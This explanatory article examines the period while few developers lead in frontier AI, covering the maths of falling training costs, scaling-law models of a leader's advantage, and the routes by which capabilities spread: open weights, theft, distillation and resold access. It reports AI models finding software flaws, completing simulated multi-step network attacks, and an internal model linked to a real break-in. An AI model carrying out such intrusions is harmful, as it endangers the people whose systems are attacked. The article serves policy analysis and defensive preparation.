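# Acting while few developers lead in AI: the window before frontier capabilities spread

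## The argument for acting while few developers lead

A few companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Once one of them develops a new ability, others can usually reproduce it later, because the cost of doing so falls from year to year. Some researchers, officials and companies conclude that societies should prepare defences, write rules and set security standards while only a few developers can produce the ability. Writers often call this period a window.

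In this debate, the frontier is the highest level of capability that any developer has reached at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) similarly defines frontier AI by what the systems can do, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary shifts as the technology improves. A fixed capability, such as finding a certain class of software flaw, is a level of ability that stays the same as the frontier advances. Diffusion is the spread of a fixed capability to more actors, by any route.

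### Training, running and copying a model

The AI models discussed here each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which the program processes enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The computing work this takes is called compute and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single basic arithmetic operation on a chip. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, name OpenAI's GPT-4 as the first model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

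Running a finished model, or inference, takes far less hardware than training it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train but only a few to run, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The weights are also easy to copy. Those of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable hard drive.

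Few organisations can pay for training at the frontier. Pilz and his co-authors put the cost of compute for GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and cite a report of up to $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023. Developers also have to spread one training run over more and more chips, which is a hard engineering problem, and the leading companies attract many of the researchers who can solve it. These companies have also grown secretive about their methods. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023.

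What outsiders can do with a model depends on how its developer releases it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and lets customers send requests, so it can charge for use, filter questions and answers, and cut a customer off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Weights also leak without the developer's consent. Meta gave its first Llama model to researchers on request, and a week later it had leaked online (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*). Even perfect secrecy would not stop capabilities from spreading, because another developer can train an equally capable model.

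### Five premises and a conclusion

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Dangerous capabilities appear first in the models of a few developers.
2. While that is so, acting on those few developers affects everyone's access to the capability.
3. The cost of a fixed capability falls, so other developers follow.
4. Some protective measures are easier, or only possible, before the others arrive.
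5. Some of these measures keep their effect afterwards.

The conclusion is that governments, companies and other bodies should take those measures now.

Events in 2026 gave the first premise strong support. On 7 April the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. According to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious and previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Outside measurements also support the premise. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier frontier models. The research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and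 placed the model around seven months ahead of the trend.

A model can be ahead of the trend without being ahead of every rival. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke of "similar results" from his company's coding model. Two or more developers may therefore have had the ability from the start, which still fits the premise that few developers lead. But Anthropic attributes its model's hacking ability to general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, competitors who only want a better programming assistant will develop the same ability without aiming for it.

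The premise has exceptions. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the structure of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, three orders of magnitude less than GPT-3. Pilz and his co-authors warn that specialised biological models like this could help someone design a weapon without a frontier budget. Such a capability may never be limited to a few developers. Developers can also miss a dangerous ability in their own models until after the public has it.

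Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, illustrates the second premise. According to the notices in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model was unavailable to customers for a time, and the company restored it to a set of US organisations after export controls on it had ended and the US government had approved. A few decisions in one country determined who could use the model, but they could restrict access to the capability only to the extent that no other developer offered a model with the same ability.

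The third premise implies that substitutes will appear. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3, which had been a frontier model four years earlier.

A software flaw is the simplest illustration of the fourth premise. A maintainer can repair it before or after criminals acquire a model that finds it, but repairing it beforehand prevents the attacks. Other measures become impossible if delayed. Governments can stop a company from training a dangerous model, but once the model exists, they have no reliable way to confirm that every copy is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, because ordinary training already leaves many copies on many chips.

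Authors most often leave the fifth premise unstated, but it determines which early measures are worth taking. Repairing a flaw in OpenBSD prevents every later model from exploiting it, whoever trains the model, while a filter that keeps a closed model from helping hackers doesn't protect anyone against an open-weight substitute. The filter still gives defenders time, so the case for it depends on how they use that time.

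### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier from policies that target a fixed capability. The frontier is whatever systems are the most advanced at the time. A government that wants to know how fast developers are approaching human-level general AI, for example, can watch the few companies with the largest training runs, and can keep doing so as the technology advances. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as being good enough to help a novice hack the US power grid. The first model at that level may be extremely expensive, but later ones cost less and less, so a government that tries to keep the ability from terrorists has to control ever more developers and, eventually, the owners of ordinary hardware.

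Toner compares this to a world in which a small nuclear weapon needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Nuclear technology never developed that way, which is one reason she thinks nonproliferation is a poor model for AI misuse.

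A policy can help limit who builds frontier AI yet fail to stop the spread of a fixed capability. In Toner's example, export controls on advanced chips cannot stop someone from putting eight GPUs in a basement, but they have a much better chance of limiting how many players can assemble the hundreds of thousands of chips that a frontier cluster may contain.

The distinction also explains how a few companies can stay in the lead while losing control over any particular capability. Heim and Pilz illustrate this in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* with a large developer that reaches a dangerous capability X. Later, a small company can afford to train a model with X, but by then the large developer has reached Y, which is even more dangerous. An official who tracked only the ranking of developers would see no change at the top, even though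 X had spread to the small company and then to individuals.

Bernardi and colleagues had made nearly the same point in 2024, distinguishing absolute from relative performance. Controls based on an absolute level of capability would apply to more and more small actors, perhaps eventually private citizens, which they considered impractical and undesirable. Controls based on relative performance, which apply to whoever is ahead, might stay feasible for longer.

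On this view, a few developers will probably stay ahead, but they could lose their lead if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have barely improved them since. In a field like that, the leaders have almost no room to improve, so the others catch up.

### Three windows

People who speak of "the window" may have any of three different periods in mind, and these end with different events.

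One window is the time available to prepare for misuse of a particular capability, which Toner calls an adaptation buffer. It closes when an open-weight release, theft or cheap retraining makes the capability widely usable. Each capability has its own window, so missing the one for software flaws does not mean missing the one for engineered viruses. A window can be shorter than the time needed to prepare. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that defending the world's cyber infrastructure might take years, while frontier capabilities would probably advance substantially within months.

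Another window is the period when a small number of parties can agree on rules and keep them. Pilz and his co-authors consider a joint pause, in which developers stop work on a class of models until they can make it safe. They expect a pause to work only while few actors have the capability, because a long pause gives others time to develop it, and they would then have to join too. Barnett applies the same reasoning to states. The United States and China dominate AI development, so a treaty could plausibly start with those two and their allies, but if development spreads to more countries, more governments will have to consent. This window closes when many developers matter to the outcome, even if none of them has yet misused AI.

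Barnett asks whether major governments could still restrict AI development enough to halt it if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. At present they might be able to, because training needs large clusters and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few data centres. They would lose this ability if too many chips ended up in untracked locations, or if better methods let a small hidden cluster do what now takes a large one. Even without these changes, the creation of a sufficiently dangerous model would make a halt much harder, because governments would then have to monitor inference as well as training, and inference needs only a few chips. Barnett counts a model as sufficiently dangerous if it could cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help someone build a model that would.

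These periods could end in any order. If a company publishes the weights of a model that is very good at finding software flaws, the time to prepare for that capability ends almost at once. Rules for the next generation of models may still concern only a few companies, though, and governments may still be able to monitor the largest clusters. Smuggling could reverse this order. Before any dangerous capability has spread, enough untracked chips could be in circulation to defeat a future halt. Barnett rates releasing a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse. He recommends early action because he sees no clear point of no return that would warn governments in time.

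### Where the idea comes from

Pilz and colleagues gave an early full statement of the first four premises in 2023. They adapted a 2020 paper in which Aaron Tucker, Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe asked what happens when AI systems need less data, replacing the drop in data needs with the falling cost of compute. They called the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible actors the "critical period". They argued that governments should use it to obtain information from the leading developers, build defences and restrict some of the physical inputs to an attack, such as laboratory equipment. In their summary, Heim and Pilz claim only that oversight of the largest developers can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

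Bernardi and colleagues, again including Heim, started from the expectation that such oversight would decline. They recommended that societies also work to reduce the harm that a given amount of diffusion does. In her 2025 essay, Toner replied to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed keeping dangerous models from malicious actors indefinitely. She shared their fear of misuse and favoured short delays, but argued that an indefinite ban on access would become invasive and ineffective.

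*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) introduced the phrase "governance window". In its mathematical model, the biggest spenders' advantage over developers with small budgets first grows and then shrinks, because each further increase in compute brings less improvement. While the advantage is large, regulators can focus on a few organisations, and trusted ones can learn to handle powerful models before everyone has them. The paper calls this period a double-edged sword, since small groups can also use it to accumulate power. It also suggests that, if the window is useful enough, a safe organisation might do good by investing faster to reach powerful systems long before the public does, an idea many advocates of early action would resist.

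Anthropic applied this reasoning to Mythos Preview, which it did not make generally available because of the large increase in capabilities, according to the model's system card. Its researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into working exploits and chain those into complete operations. Through Project Glasswing, the company offered the model to selected defenders first because it expected such capabilities to spread soon. A later Anthropic page, *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, forecasts wide access "within months". Anthropic sells the restricted model and argues in the Project Glasswing announcement for a lasting American lead in AI, so its forecasts need checking against the record of how fast rivals have caught up. It has meanwhile widened access. In August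 2026 it added Mythos 5 to its security product, and on 6 October it announced three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals, all of which include Mythos 5.1.

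## Why a fixed capability gets cheaper while the frontier stays expensive

Training a model to a given standard gets cheaper because chip makers sell more computing power per dollar each year and researchers find methods that need less of it. Pilz and colleagues use a simple model of these two trends to explain both why capabilities spread and why the biggest spenders keep reaching new ones first.

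### The access effect and the performance effect

A developer turns money into performance in two steps. It buys computing operations, and the hardware's price performance determines how many it gets per dollar. It then uses those operations for training, and its algorithmic efficiency determines how good the resulting model is. As a formula,

performance = f(h(i))

where i is the investment in dollars, h converts dollars into operations, and f converts operations into performance. Pilz and colleagues call the combined function compute investment efficiency. By performance they mean a direct measurement, such as accuracy on test data. They use capability for what a model can do in the world, such as solving programming problems. Performance rises smoothly, while capabilities may appear abruptly.

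Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The company Mosaic claimed in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the 2020 price.

These efficiency gains have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys more performance each year for every developer, which keeps the largest investors ahead. If one company spends $100 million on a training run and another spends $1 million, a better algorithm helps both, but the richer company still has a hundred times as much compute. The richer company will therefore be able to develop a capability that needs more performance than any existing model has before the other can, and it may have no competitors at that level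 until efficiency improves again.

This basic version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that all developers get the same efficiency gains, and that they use only models they trained themselves. But AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest investors. The leaders widen their lead further by keeping their methods secret and, in some cases, by designing their own chips. Published weights, theft and paid access narrow the lead.

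Training has become cheaper, but the frontier stays expensive because the leading developers choose not to spend less. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that efficiency gains typically cause "companies to spend more, not less, on training models". Amodei argues that a smarter model is worth so much that companies put the whole saving into building one.

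Pilz and colleagues want the largest investors to use this lead to test their models for dangerous capabilities and build defences with those models. They also want these developers to give vetted researchers controlled access to advanced models instead of publishing the weights. They doubt that commercial incentives will always produce this behaviour, so they want governments to scrutinise the companies and, where necessary, require tests and information-sharing.

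### How long a hundredfold fall in cost takes

Suppose the first model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million to train. If hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and better algorithms cut the required compute by a factor of 3 each year, the cost falls by a factor of 1.4 × 3 = 4.2 a year. After t years, it is $100 million / 4.2^t. It reaches $1 million when 4.2^t = 100, which takes ln(100) / ln(4.2), or about 3.2 years.

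| Algorithmic progress per year | Cost after one year | Years until $1 million | Years until $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | $24 million | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| 6x | $12 million | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| 60x | $1.2 million | 1.0 | 2.6 |

The calculation covers only the compute for one successful training run. A real follower also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, so its costs fall more slowly. But it could skip much of the training by starting from published weights.

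A capability also takes longer to become affordable if it starts at a higher price. If costs fall 4.2x a year, a capability that first costs $1 billion takes 4.8 years to reach $1 million, while one that first costs $100 million takes 3.2 years. If the leaders keep raising their budgets and small developers do not, each new capability will take longer than the last to reach the same small developer.

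### Estimates of algorithmic progress

For several years, most writers put algorithmic progress at about 3x a year, a figure from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which studied models from 2012 to 2023. Other methods gave similar results. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay on large language models (LLMs), lists Amodei's guess of about 4x and an estimate of about 3x based on the falling prices of open models.

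Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers that Google DeepMind funded, fitted 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to a common scale. It needed a common scale because models soon reach the top score on any one test, so no single test covers many years. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, rising as capability exceeds difficulty and falling as it drops below.

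They then assumed that

capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that had the same training recipe. Only three families had enough data, all of them versions of Meta's Llama, and the average k was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

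The result depends heavily on k, which reflects how much capability extra compute adds. If it adds little, better algorithms must account for more of the progress. The Llama 2 models alone give an estimate of about 4x a year and the Llama 3.1 models about 20x, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1x to 50x. Using only the models with the best algorithms for their time, they got about 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

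*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest prominent figure. It uses a simpler method, fitting a line for each of several capability levels through the models that reached that level with record-low compute between 2023 and 2025. On the median line, the compute requirement falls by 16x a year. A weighted average of the lines, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives a fall of about 60x a year, equivalent to halving every two months. The author's forecast for the following year was lower, about 20x, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 200x.

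Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The 3x estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI also counts post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, follow instructions or use tools. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the stronger model's capabilities while using about 3 per cent of the original training compute. Excluding distillation makes sense for measuring scientific progress, but a developer trying to catch up can use any shortcut, including the leader's outputs, so the estimate probably understates how quickly the compute needed to catch up falls.

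Other differences come from weak data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay, reports published estimates from about 1.1x to 300x a year. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so trend lines like MIRI's are often fitted to only a handful of models and can give absurd results such as 30,000x a year. Statistical models avoid some of this noise, but they often assume that every developer has equally good algorithms at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that, because this assumption is wrong, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one such model estimated.

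Benchmarks can also make a small new model look as good as an older one when it is worse in use, because developers increasingly train models to do well on popular tests and test questions leak into training data. A commenter on LessWrong, where the full text of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* was posted, raised these points and thought the estimate was too high. The commenter added that newer models are more likely to have reasoning training. The author replied that this is itself algorithmic progress, but conceded that a reasoning model may be replacing training compute with extra compute each time it runs. In that case, someone who wants to use the capability would spend less on training and more on running the model.

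An Epoch AI essay puts the rate at about 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2x to 50x. At 10x, the cost of the $100 million capability falls to $1 million in 1.7 years. At 2x this takes 4.5 years, and at 50x just over one. The evidence doesn't justify a narrower range. But 3x now looks low for a follower who can use distillation and post-training, and 60x is high even by its author's forecast, so a planner might expect the fall to take one and a half to two years but prepare for it to take only one.

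These gains may come more from better data than from better algorithms. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) suggests this is true of pre-training, based on a comparison of model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and datasets from OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of web pages, to the much larger and better filtered UltraFineWeb. If so, how fast capabilities spread depends partly on who owns the data. Anyone can download UltraFineWeb, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data that they keep private.

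### When a leader's advantage peaks

The falling cost of a fixed capability shows when a follower will reach a given point. It doesn't show how much better the leader will be by then. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach and colleagues derive the rise and later fall of the leader's advantage from a scaling law, an equation fitted to past training runs:

L = A·C^(−α) + L₀

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants. L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The paper's main version sets A to 1070, α to 0.155 and L₀ to 1.7. Because the exponent α is small, multiplying the compute by 10 removes only about 30 per cent of the loss above L₀, and the next tenfold increase removes about 30 per cent of what remains.

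They then compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10²⁰ FLOP. The "meek" developer spends $1,000 every year, while the leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. Both benefit from better hardware (1.4x a year) and better algorithms (2.8x). Write g for this shared growth, 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92, and s for the leader's spending growth, 3.57. If C₀ is the compute at the start, the difference in loss after t years is

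gap = A·C₀^(−α) · [g^(−αt) − (g·s)^(−αt)]

The gap is zero at the start. It grows as the leader pulls ahead, then shrinks as both developers approach L₀. It peaks where its derivative is zero, which happens when

ln(g) · g^(−αt) = ln(g·s) · (g·s)^(−αt)

Dividing both sides by ln(g) and by (g·s)^(−αt) leaves s^(αt) = ln(g·s) / ln(g), and taking logarithms gives

t = ln[ln(g·s) / ln(g)] / (α · ln(s))

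With the paper's figures, ln(g·s) / ln(g) is about 1.93 and ln(s) is about 1.27. The formula then gives a peak after 3.3 years if α is 0.155, or after 9.1 years if α is 0.057, as in an older scaling law. The paper gives the longer time as "about 10" years. The uncertainty in α therefore changes the estimated time to the peak by a factor of almost three.

Faster algorithmic progress makes the peak come earlier, because it pushes both developers towards L₀. With α at 0.155, the peak comes at 2.4 years if progress is 6x a year and at 1.3 years if it is 60x a year.

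In a numerical example using these equations, each developer starts with a loss 0.85 above L₀. The gap between them peaks at 0.20, when the meek developer's loss is 0.42 above L₀ and the leader's is 0.22 above it. After ten years the gap has fallen to 0.09, although the leader now spends about $340 million a year and the meek developer still spends $1,000.

C₀ doesn't appear in the formula for t, so a different budget changes only the year from which t is counted, which is when that budget was enough for a state-of-the-art model. The paper's estimate of that year for $1,000 is 2017. A developer who can always spend $100 million, roughly the reported compute cost of GPT-4 in 2023, would be furthest behind in 2026 with the higher exponent and in 2032 with the lower one.

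In this model, the window before the follower catches up gets longer with each successive level of performance, even after the leader's advantage has peaked and the gap in loss is shrinking. The leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g·s each year and the follower's only by g, so the follower needs 1.93 times as long to reach any given loss. The follower reaches the leader's year-3 level in year 6 and its year-10 level in year 19. The convergence claim amounts to saying that late gains in loss matter little. If a dangerous capability depends on one of those gains, the follower will be without it for years.

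### The authors' check against real models

Gundlach and colleagues used data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks commercial models, to see whether cheaper models were catching up with the best ones. They compared the best overall score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with the best score among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (the short pieces of text that language models process). The cheaper models had come very close to the best ones.

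This supports a different part of their theory, about the cost of running a model. They assume that a fixed price per token buys access to a model nine times as large each year. Under their scaling law, a model ten times as large corresponds to a hundred times as much training compute, so a user with a small budget catches up much faster than a developer with a small budget. But many cheap models come from rich companies that use what they learned from their expensive ones, so the success of these cheap models doesn't show that someone with little money can train one independently. It does show that capabilities soon become cheap to use, which matters a great deal for misuse.

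The check on training was inconclusive. Training budgets are mostly secret, so the paper used parameter counts as a rough substitute and compared small models with the best ones. The gap appeared constant or even growing. This is weak evidence either way, because parameter counts are available only for open models, and developers can train a small model for unusually long or distil it from a larger one. The timing also didn't fit the theory well, which predicts the gap to peak around 2027 for models with 7 billion parameters, whereas the largest gap in MMLU-Pro scores came in 2023 and 2024.

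### Where convergence could fail

Models with a small difference in loss can differ greatly in what they can do. Most text needs no arithmetic, so learning the rules of arithmetic barely changes the average loss, and the same could be true of rare expertise in hacking or biology. *Meek Models* also uses an information-theoretic measure, the amount of text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better. With a 5 per cent chance of error, its formula gives about 13 tokens when the gap between the models peaks and 30 in year ten, so the models are harder to tell apart by then but still far from the same.

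Long tasks also favour the leader. Gundlach and colleagues converted loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and required several correct answers in a row. The more correct answers they required, the longer the leader's advantage lasted. If one model gets each step right 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent, the first completes a ten-step task 35 per cent of the time and the second 11 per cent. A full cyberattack also requires many steps, so the window for it may stay open after small developers can match the leader on single steps. Simpler abilities, such as recognising a common type of bug, may reach small developers as quickly as the falling-cost calculation suggests.

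**Reinforcement learning and self-generated data.** The scaling law describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, where returns diminish because there is only so much to learn. In reinforcement learning, a model instead tries things and receives rewards for success, so it can acquire skills that no human text contains. Developers also train models on data that other models wrote. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their conclusions hold under these methods.

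Recent progress gives some reason for that doubt. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, a type that developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. These findings don't refute the scaling law, because the method for detecting accelerations gave false alarms in 38 per cent of simulated cases and the capability scale measures benchmark results, not loss. But they show that diminishing returns on text had not slowed the frontier by late 2025.

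The window could lengthen if new skills require large private collections of training exercises and a lot of trial and error, because followers may then need more time to match the leader. But if followers can collect a leader's outputs and train on them, they can skip most of that work, and the window shortens as soon as the leader sells access.

In some activities, a slight advantage decides the result. Pilz and colleagues give the examples of court cases and financial trading, where a marginally faster program can take the whole profit. *Meek Models* likewise accepts that a developer whose compute keeps growing exponentially might keep extending its lead in competitive games, although returns may diminish again close to perfect play.

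If attack and defence in cyberspace are contests of this kind, the leader's models could keep protecting people after attackers have acquired strong models of their own. But this helps only those who use the better model. An attacker who finds an unrepaired server needs only a fixed level of ability to exploit a known flaw, so the window for such targets closes at the normal speed, however far ahead the leader is.

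**Gains that need scale.** The falling-cost calculation assumes that a new method saves the same share of compute for everyone. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with *Meek Models*, tested this assumption by training small models with and without important inventions of the past decade. Earlier work had estimated the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000x. At small scale, the tested inventions together gave less than 10x, and known improvements that the paper did not test added less than another 10x.

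Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that work better at large scale. The main one is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of compute. If that trend continues up to the largest training runs of 2023, the advantage reaches about 350x. On a logarithmic scale, that is 72 per cent of the total gain the newer paper finds, which is 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had credited the transformer with only about 20 per cent. For a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved by only 20x in ten years. Moore's law, the historical doubling of transistor counts about every two years, would give 32x over the same period.

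*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025), a University of Chicago study, found a similar pattern. Combining three methods that help at any scale produced a gain of up to 3.5x on small models, while methods whose benefits depend on scale made those models worse. The study estimates from published results that the transformer gave a 20x to 50x gain in larger training runs.

Both studies used small models. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with at most 29 million parameters and extrapolated the trend over several orders of magnitude. They did not test better data or post-training. Their estimate of 2.1x a year is well below the other recent figures, so they may have missed part of the progress.

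If the finding holds, it lengthens the window before individuals catch up much more than the window before companies do. At the 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar that *Meek Models* assumes, $1 million buys about 10²³ FLOP, more than the 1.3 × 10²² at which the later paper calculates its full gain. A company with that budget would benefit from almost everything the leaders have discovered, if it knew the methods. Someone with $1,000 has a thousandth of that compute and would gain less from the same discoveries, so the last column of the table above probably underestimates how long it will take before individuals could train such a model themselves.

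Scale also affects who makes the discoveries. Josephson, one of the Chicago researchers, argues that developers without large clusters may overlook the most valuable methods, which can look useless or harmful in a small experiment. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress, objects that skilled people can extrapolate from small tests, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford frontier-scale experiments. Josephson replies that the leaders' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips.

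The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how far a well-funded follower can get. US export controls limited its access to the best chips, yet it reported training DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours. Meta had used 30.8 million hours on better chips for Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's figures, and the two models differ in many ways, so Sanderson and colleagues treat the elevenfold reduction in GPU-hours as a rough estimate. The methods that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, and a developer with $1,000 would not have enough compute to use them.

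## How long the window lasts

Falling training costs give only a rough idea of when other developers will catch up. A more direct method is to compare the release date of a new open-weight model with that of an older closed model that does as well on the same tests. In 2026 measurements on cyber tasks, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, though the time between releases is only part of the window.

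### Five dates behind one lag

A capability usually spreads in this order:

1. A developer has a model with the capability inside its own laboratory.
2. The developer announces the model.
3. A rival developer of closed models matches it.
4. Someone publishes the weights of a comparable model.
5. The actor of concern can run such a model.

Most published estimates of the lag measure the time between the release of a closed model and the release of weights for a comparable one. They leave out the time the developer had the model before announcing it and the time users need to get the published weights working. A spy who steals a model's weights can also run the model before its developer announces it.

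Outsiders rarely learn when a laboratory first had a capability. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, describes a case in which they found out afterwards. OpenAI's investigation identified IM1, an internal research model that no customer could use, as the main driver of a break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Results from a simulated attack called The Last Ones show how soon other developers can follow the first. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses it to test whether a model can take over a company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, one version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and a later version in six. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 sixteen days later, and a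 cyber version of that model also reached the final step in its best attempt. On 27 July, 111 days after Anthropic's announcement, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which had completed the attack once in ten attempts.

An attacker who needed only one success in ten attempts therefore had to wait less than four months for an open-weight model, but one who needed six in ten had to wait longer. Whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Mythos Preview also depends on the test. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of Epoch AI's analysis, GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the earlier trend in cyber capability, while Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead.

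### Routes to the same capability

Others can get a capability in five main ways. They can develop a comparable model independently, download one that somebody else has released, distil a model by training their own on its outputs, or steal the weights. They can also buy access to the closed model through an intermediary who has an account with the developer, even if the developer would have refused them as customers.

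These routes open at different times. Theft is possible as soon as the weights exist, and it gives the thief the original model, including abilities no rival has matched. Distillation and resold access are possible only after the developer gives at least some customers access. A developer that discovers a reseller can close the account, but it can't take back outputs a distiller has already collected. Independent development can start at any time, and an open release gives everyone the weights at once.

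An actor needs only one of these routes to work, so the wait is as long as the fastest of them. Commey models this by giving each route a constant chance of success per unit of time, called a rate. If the routes are independent, their rates add up:

λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

and the average wait is 1/λ. Suppose an actor has three routes, each of which alone would take three years on average. The combined rate is 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 per year, so the average wait is one year. If the developer secures its weights so well that theft becomes impossible, the average wait rises to a year and a half. Closing a second route raises it to three years.

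Commey acknowledges that real routes aren't fully independent. A breakthrough that one company publishes speeds up every other developer at once. But the calculation shows why better security at one company may delay the spread of capabilities by only months. It also shows that the window differs in length for each actor. A state intelligence agency may be able to use all five routes, while a lone criminal may have to wait for published weights or a reseller. Commey stresses that the interval between two release dates does not reveal how long either actor would wait.

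### The AI Security Institute's study

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most detailed public measurement of the lag in cyber capabilities. It covers GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were both candidates for the strongest open-weight model on cyber when they were released. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release.

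AISI gave the models 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 someone with one to three years in the field, 19 someone with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. A model had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. AISI has 96 such tasks but used these 70 so it could compare the results with those of older models. When it ran the full set with a larger token limit, the same closed models remained the closest match.

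GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also ran the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. On one range, The Last Ones, each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

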